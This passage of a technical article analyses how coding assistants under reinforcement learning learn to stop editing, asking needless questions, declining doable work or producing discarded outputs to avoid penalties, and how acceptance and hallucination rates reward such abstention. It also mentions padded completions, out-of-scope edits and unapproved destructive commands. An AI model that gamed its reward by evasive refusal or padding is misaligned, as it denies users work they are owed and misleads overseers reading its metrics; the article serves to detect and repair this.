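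A budget suits live products because it needs no ambiguity labels. It would have limited Composer's questions even under a faulty reward, though it would not have made them useful. The right budget depends on the mix of requests. Every task in this experiment had a damaged specification. If only a fifth of real requests were like that and the rest needed no questions, the equivalent of 0.75 would be 0.15.

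### Deciding at run time

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) leaves the decision whether to ask out of training. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might mean and weight them by plausibility. For each possible question, it simulates the user's reply, revises the weights and estimates the value of the best action under the new weights. The assistant asks only if that estimate, minus a penalty for the exchange, is higher than the value of acting at once.

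On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as a wish for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

The method also allows for users who correct a mistake without being asked. In the earlier example of an ambiguous request, the user might explain what they meant after a wrong edit, so that a second edit succeeds 90% of the time. If the penalty for the wrong edit is only 0.3, because it is easy to spot and undo, editing at once averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3), or 0.75, compared with 0.6 for asking first. If the penalty is a full point, editing at once averages 0.4 and asking is better. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct answers, REVOIR was the only method they compared that reduced the total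 number of questions and corrections.

A rule applied at run time can't drift during training, but it depends on accurate estimates. Coding agents often overrate their own patches, which would lead the rule to choose acting when it should ask. Extra reasoning alone does not solve this, since ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when given more effort. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, and simulating replies takes extra computation on every request.

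### Patient users and damaged requests

All these training methods and tests rely on simulated users, who answer every question and never get annoyed. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) calls such users an "easy mode" for agents. It found that 1.0% of messages from a GPT-4o simulator were short, compared with 15.3% from people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users used polite expressions in 39.2% of their turns and real users in 19.9%. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap between simulated and real users.

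These differences can carry over into the trained model. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained the same assistant against different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. When the simulator was a language model told to play a user, people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time. On a separate benchmark, the choice of simulator made no significant difference for coding and maths. That is mildly reassuring, but the benchmark scored single replies and did not test whether an assistant asked too many questions.

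More realistic simulators may help. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) bases its simulated users on records of developers working with coding agents, and some of these users make vague requests or change their minds. Wrong replies from a simulator can also make the trained model worse. When Li and colleagues used a weak simulator, its reply was consistent with the user's intent in only one of eight cases they checked, and the trained model's F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.677.

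CLARITI and the budgeted model were tested only on requests with something missing or wrong, so their results can't show how often they would ask needless questions when a request is clear. Measuring this requires including clear requests in the test.

Real users may also leave. Suppose a fifth of them give up when the model asks a question, and those sessions score 0. On the hard request where the user has nothing to add, asking then averages −0.08 before any penalty for asking, compared with −0.1 for editing, so the model improves its score by driving users away. If each departure instead scores −0.5, asking averages −0.18 and that incentive disappears. On the ambiguous request, asking still averages 0.54, compared with 0 for editing at once.

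## Reading the metrics and testing a repair

Coding companies often quote the acceptance rate, which is the share of shown edits that users accept. Requests without an edit don't count, so a model can raise its rate by avoiding hard requests. In this invented example, a later version of a coding agent makes edits on half as many requests as an earlier one.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
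| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Edits | 800 | 400 |
| Accepted edits | 560 | 340 |
| Rejected edits | 240 | 60 |
| Acceptance rate | 70% | 85% |
| Accepted edits per request | 56% | 34% |

The acceptance rate rises by 15 points, but users get 220 fewer accepted edits. The bottom row is the edit rate multiplied by the acceptance rate, or 0.8 × 0.7 for the earlier version and 0.4 × 0.85 for the later one.

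Suppose the later version makes the same edits as before on the 400 requests it still attempts. Users would then have accepted 220 of the 400 edits it dropped, or 55%. Dropping those edits raised the acceptance rate because 55% is below the earlier average of 70%, but it helped users only if 55% is also below the answering threshold. The threshold is 50% with an error penalty of 1, which makes the later version worse, and 75% with a penalty of 3, which makes it better. If the threshold is 25%, dropping any edit with a chance of acceptance between 25% and 70% raises the acceptance rate but harms the user.

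The 34% is accurate only if none of the other 600 requests led to an accepted edit later. If the model asked questions on those requests, and users eventually accepted edits on 250 of them, the later version's total would be 590, more than the earlier version's 560. A team should therefore follow each request until the user moves on, and count an accepted edit in any turn.

### Cursor's figures for Tab and Composer

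Cursor's retrained Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accept about 1% more suggestions for the same amount of typing (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.011).

That can still be a clear gain, because programmers see fewer wrong suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain do not give the starting acceptance rate, but if it was 30%, programmers shown 1,000 suggestions would have accepted 300 and rejected 700. With the new model they would see 790, accept about 303 and reject about 487, which is about 30% fewer rejections.

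The extra 1% suggests that the new model did more than hide some of the old one's suggestions, because hiding alone would normally reduce acceptances. But the calculation doesn't account for the length of suggestions. If the new ones are shorter, programmers could accept slightly more of them and still get less code.

Jackson and colleagues report results for Composer 1.5 from A/B testing, which compares versions of a product on different groups of users. Edits that persist in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the edit rate alongside these figures, or say whether they measured persistent edits as a share of edits or of requests.

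If the figure for lasting edits is a share of all edits, and the change is relative, a small drop in editing would cancel the gain. For example, if the edit rate fell from 60% to 58.5%, users would get slightly fewer lasting edits per request. The other two figures could also improve, because a user who has just received a question has no edit to complain about, and a question is usually quicker to produce than an edit. A version that asked questions more often could therefore have produced all three results. Nothing published suggests that this happened, and Cursor does monitor the edit rate, but readers outside the company can't rule it out.

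### Why GitHub stopped relying on acceptance

GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also optimises for accepted-and-retained characters, the amount of suggested text that stays in the programmer's code. With a new custom model, this measure rose by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

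Counting retained characters accounts for a suggestion's size and whether the programmer later deletes it. An average per suggestion doesn't reveal abstention because it leaves out the times when the model showed nothing, but an average per hour of work would fall if the model stopped helping with hard code. GitHub's test metrics include the share of completions shown, which would also reveal abstention, but GitHub gives no figure for it.

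Counting characters also favours padding. An early version of the model trained with reinforcement learning wrote overlong completions with too many comments, and GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary commentary. The company does not say which part of the reward caused the model to write this way.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues had already found a bias towards short suggestions in *When to Show a Suggestion?*. They trained a model on Copilot's records to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion. They then cut off correct solutions to 164 Python problems at every possible point, producing candidates from a single token to the whole solution. When the prompt already contained at least the first line of the solution, the candidate with the highest predicted acceptance ended in the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was only the first token.

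The first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than all of it, so rewarding acceptance encourages a model to make shorter suggestions. The experiment ranked ready-made candidates and did not train a model on this reward. The predictor was also trained only on Copilot's own suggestions, which may already have been short.

In the same work, Mozannar and colleagues estimate how much hiding suggestions can raise the acceptance rate. They tested a filter on past records, in which programmers had accepted 22.5% of the suggestions they saw. The filter could have hidden 52.9% of those suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of that group. They calculate that hiding them would have raised acceptance to 45.6%, but expect this to be an overestimate.

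Counting the suggestions directly gives a lower figure. Programmers accepted 225 of 1,000 suggestions. The filter hides 529, including about 46 of the accepted ones, which leaves 179 acceptances among 471 suggestions, an acceptance rate of 38%. The published formula removes 4.6% of the acceptances, but it should remove acceptances equal to 4.6% of all suggestions. With the correct count, the acceptance rate still rises by more than 15 points, but programmers lose a fifth of the suggestions they would have accepted.

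Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how much time the filter saves. Let v be the time a programmer needs to check a suggestion, l the wait for it, w the time to write the code after rejecting it and e the time to fix it after accepting it. Mozannar and colleagues show that a suggestion wastes time on average if its chance of acceptance is below

(v + l)/(w − e).

With 4 seconds to check, 1 second to wait, 30 seconds to write and 10 seconds to fix, this threshold is 25%. The formula would let a team set the threshold from measured times instead of guessing at a penalty, but the times are hard to predict. The researchers' best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time. They also warn that a rejected suggestion can still be useful. It might, for example, give the programmer an idea.

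### Hallucination rates that fall through silence

Benchmarks of factual knowledge have a similar problem. AA-Omniscience instructs models to answer hard questions only if they are confident. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use c, p, i and a for the numbers of right, partly right, wrong and declined questions, and define

accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a).

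The hallucination rate falls both when a model declines a question it would have got wrong, which lowers i, and when it declines one it would have got right, which leaves i the same but raises a. Accuracy falls only in the second case, so the two figures need to be read together.

Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) describes the good kind of change. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the hallucination rate fell from 61% to 36%, and the attempt rate fell from 82% to 70%. Accuracy stayed about the same. The benchmark's index, which is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, rose from 14 to 26. These figures imply that both models got about 46% of questions right. Out of 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 330 to 200 and declined questions rose from 180 to 300, so the newer model was mostly declining questions that the older one got wrong.

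Some small models do well on the same benchmark by declining to answer most of the questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that MiniCPM5-2B attempts only 29% of the questions and answers 8% of the full set correctly. Its index is −12, while Qwen3.5 9B scores −53 despite getting twice as many right. The even smaller MiniCPM5-1B scored −1, while other models of its size scored between −70 and −89 (*OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B*, 2026).

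A model that declined every question would score 0. Jackson, Keating and colleagues note that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in their original comparison. They considered the problem rare because no model in that comparison attempted fewer than 42% of the questions. MiniCPM5-2B has since attempted a much smaller share.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current table for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which means it gets about 12% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, because those wrong answers are divided by only the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly. The small model LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate of 8%, the third lowest. Ranking models by hallucination rate alone would therefore put LFM3-1.7B above the most accurate model.

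Benchmarks also define hallucination rate differently. *KGHaluBench* (2026) counts hallucinations as a share of all questions. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both match the reference descriptions in 38.8% of cases, but their hallucination rates are 30% and 58.7%. The remaining responses are abstentions, about 31% for Llama and 3% for Gemma. Under Artificial Analysis's definition, the same responses would give hallucination rates of about 49% and 96%.

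For a coding agent, accepted edits per request play the part of accuracy.

### Plotting every kind of response

When a model's edit rate falls, a team can start by plotting how it responds to all requests at each checkpoint. Each response should go into exactly one category, such as an edit, an explanation, a clarifying question, a refusal, an invalid tool call or an output cut off at a limit. The total must include outputs that the training software discards before scoring, since a model can learn to produce more of those. The team can then see which category grew as edits fell, and would check a different part of the reward code for a rise in questions than for a rise in broken tool calls.

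Comparing each checkpoint with the one before it can miss a steady decline. Suppose a team samples 10,000 requests per checkpoint and the edit rate is 60%. The difference between two checkpoints then has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a real fall of 0.3 points is too small to detect. With a new checkpoint every five hours, such falls add up to about 10 points in a week. The team should therefore compare each checkpoint with a fixed earlier one.

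The requests may also have changed. If many users start asking for explanations, the edit rate falls even though the model is the same. A team can distinguish a change in the requests from a change in the model by continuing to serve the earlier checkpoint to a small random share of users. If its edit rate falls too, the requests have changed.

The same comparison helps with acceptance, which depends partly on what programmers are doing. In a study of 21 programmers, Mozannar and colleagues predicted acceptance with 62% accuracy from Copilot's records, and 84% when they also knew the programmer's state, such as whether they were thinking or looking something up.

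### Splitting by difficulty and ambiguity

An overall question rate counts both good questions and evasive ones. If questions increase only on ambiguous requests, the model may be getting better at noticing what it doesn't know. If they increase on requests that are clear but hard, it is more likely avoiding penalties. If they also increase on easy, clear requests, that would fit the shared bias in the experiments by Che and colleagues, where training on hard questions led a model to stop answering easy ones.

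The labels should not come from the model under investigation, because its tendency to abstain would make requests look harder or more ambiguous. A team can label difficulty using the success rate of a fixed earlier checkpoint on simulated copies of the requests, but ambiguity is harder to label.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, label it by what happens when agents try the task. They start with tasks that agents can do or make good progress on, remove a piece of information from the request and run several attempts without letting the agent ask. They then sort the results:

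- Outcome-critical: every attempt fails.
- Divergent: some attempts succeed, but the outcomes vary.
- Benign: every attempt succeeds, so the agents can infer what is missing.

If every attempt fails with the same result, a judge model checks whether the shortened request has become a different but valid task. For example, removing "between the age of 18-34" from a request for users leaves a clear request for all users. The researchers exclude such cases.

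Questions are usually worth asking on outcome-critical requests and usually needless on benign ones. The method needs enough attempts, though, because an agent that succeeds 30% of the time would fail three in a row about a third of the time, and the request would wrongly appear outcome-critical. The labels also depend on the agents used, because a stronger agent may infer what a weaker one can't.

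### Forcing attempts

In the next test, the team reruns requests on which the model asked a question or declined, this time without those options. The team can remove the tool for asking questions and instruct the model to make its best edit. Tests or human reviewers then score the edits in an isolated copy of the project, so that no user receives an experimental edit.

If the success rate on these forced attempts is above the answering threshold and about the same as at the earlier checkpoint, the model is declining work it can still do. Che and colleagues found this with factual questions. If the success rate has fallen since the earlier checkpoint, training has damaged the model's ability, and raising the reward for edits would mostly produce bad edits. If the success rate was always below the threshold, declining may be correct.

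In the opening example, forced attempts on the abandoned requests should succeed about 55% of the time. A sample of 100 would measure this rate to within about 10 points, which is precise enough to distinguish 55% from a threshold of 25% but not from one of 50%.

Forcing the model to edit can also change how it works. A model that has rarely edited difficult code over thousands of training updates may do so carelessly when told to, and the instruction itself will cause some failures. Running the same forced test on the earlier checkpoint gives a fair comparison.

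### Checking whether answers change the edit

Even if a model often succeeds when forced to attempt a task, its questions may still have been useful, because the user's answers might have raised the success rate further. The remaining check is to compare results with and without those answers.

Pu and colleagues ran each incomplete task with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user. These are their results for 100 incomplete bug-fixing and coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

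| Model | Runs with a question | Solved without the tool | Solved with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 69% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

GPT-5.2 asked far more questions than the others, and on these tasks the answers helped a lot. Its high question rate alone would have looked like a fault. However, small differences in such tests mean little. Gemini 3 Flash's average score for partial progress was 7 points higher in the runs with the tool, even though it never asked anything.

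On another set of 100 tasks, which required agents to use many different tools, GPT-5.2 was less efficient. Its success rate rose by 32 points with about 480 questions over 300 runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 31 points with about 210. A judge model found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions in 38% of the runs where it asked any. These models are no longer current, but the gain in success rate can be compared with the number of questions for any model.

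Pu and colleagues also tested how Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to information about the user's availability. When the prompt described a very busy executive, the model asked 124 questions and its score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points. When the prompt described a supervisor waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The first 124 questions therefore added about 0.13 points each, and the additional 142 added about 0.06 each. If a small change to the prompt cuts needless questions without reducing success much, the team may not need to change the reward.

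*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measures the questions an agent asks about programming problems. It removes or blurs information in complete tasks, and a scripted user supplies that information when the agent asks about it. Key question coverage is the share of the user's main intentions that the agent's questions address. Missing premises recall is the share of the removed technical details that the agent recovers. GPT-4o solved 89% of tasks with the details supplied and only 9% without them, so answers can make a large difference when the information really is missing.

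Their measure of speed, average turns to clarify, has the same kind of gap as the acceptance rate. It counts only details that the agent recovers, so tasks where it recovers none drop out of the average. Aider-GPT5 looks more efficient than Claude Opus 4.1, averaging 1.58 turns against 1.90, but it recovers 40% of the details while Opus recovers 93%.

Efficiency-adjusted recall fixes this problem. It averages a score over all the missing details. A detail recovered on turn t earns 1/log₂(t + 1), which is 1 on the first turn and 0.63 on the second, and an unrecovered detail earns 0. Aider-GPT5 scores 0.29 and Opus 0.61. Every task in *ClarEval* is ambiguous, so its measures can't show how often a model asks questions when the request is clear.

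Live sessions have no list of missing details, so a team could replay a session from the point where the model asked its question, once with the user's real answer and once with the reply "use your best judgement". If both replays usually pass the same tests, the answer made little difference. Comparing only the text of the edits would be misleading, because a model often writes different code on two runs even with the same information.

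### Testing a repair in both directions

The repair may be to score broken calls that were going unscored, or to give useful questions a share of the reward for the later edit if they were getting no credit. Training with the repaired reward should start from a checkpoint saved before editing declined, because a model that has nearly stopped editing produces few edits to reinforce. A second run with the old reward, from the same checkpoint and on the same data, shows what would have happened without the repair.

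A higher edit rate does not prove that the repair worked. In this invented comparison, 60% of requests are clear and need an edit, 20% are ambiguous enough to need a question, and 20% need only an explanation.

| | Before the decline | After the decline | Flat penalty for no edit | Question shares credit for later edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear requests edited at once | 90% | 40% | 98% | 90% |
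| Ambiguous requests met with a question | 50% | 90% | 5% | 70% |
| Explanation requests left unedited | 97% | 100% | 60% | 97% |
| Overall edit rate | 65% | 26% | 86% | 61% |

The flat penalty gives the highest edit rate, but the model now guesses at ambiguous requests and changes code when the user only wanted an explanation. The repair in the last column has a lower edit rate than the original model and handles ambiguous requests better. To show these differences, a test set needs clear requests, ambiguous requests and requests for an explanation. The results also need to include success rates, because a model could make edits for every clear request and still make them badly.

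A model can also be over-eager while making an edit the user wanted. The test should count changes outside the scope of the request, such as a renamed function in a file the user never mentioned. It should count destructive commands run without approval separately, since one can do more harm than many needless questions.

Factual benchmarks give another reason to test a repair for both too much and too little abstention. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist, where they should decline to give a meaning. The models that decline these most often also tend to decline more questions about real concepts. A repair that reduces one problem may likewise worsen the other.

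After the offline tests, a live trial can randomly assign users to the repaired model or the current one. The main measure should be the share of requests that lead to an accepted edit that lasts, including edits made after the model asks a question. Requests where the user leaves after a question should still count in the total. If about 34% of requests lead to such an edit, detecting a change of 1 percentage point with 80% probability takes roughly 36,000 requests per version, and more if a few users make most of the requests. Detecting a change of 5 percentage points takes about 1,400 per version.

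The trial also has to last long enough to show whether early changes persist. In Bottman and Oblomkov's code experiment, an early dip reversed. A team that stopped at such a dip could reject a reward that was beginning to work. An early rise in editing could also fade.

### Suggested alarm rules

The rules below are suggestions. Nobody has published tested limits for this problem, and the numbers should change with the product.

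1. Hold a release if the edit rate on clear requests is more than 3 points below that of a fixed earlier checkpoint.
2. Investigate if the acceptance rate rises while lasting accepted edits per request fall.
3. Investigate if invalid or discarded outputs double on the hardest fifth of tasks, even if the overall rate barely moves.
4. Run forced attempts every week on a sample of requests that the model declined or questioned, and review the reward if their success rate is more than 10 points above the answering threshold.
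5. Review the questions if replays show that fewer than a third of them improve the result.
6. Hold a release if the model edits code on more than 5% of requests for an explanation, or if it asks about outcome-critical requests 10 points less often than before.

Small samples will trigger some of these alarms by chance. A team that checks six rates at every five-hour checkpoint, and sounds an alarm when one worsens by three standard errors, should expect about one false alarm a month. An alarm should therefore pause the release and start the diagnosis, but the team should not change the reward until a person has read some of the conversations.
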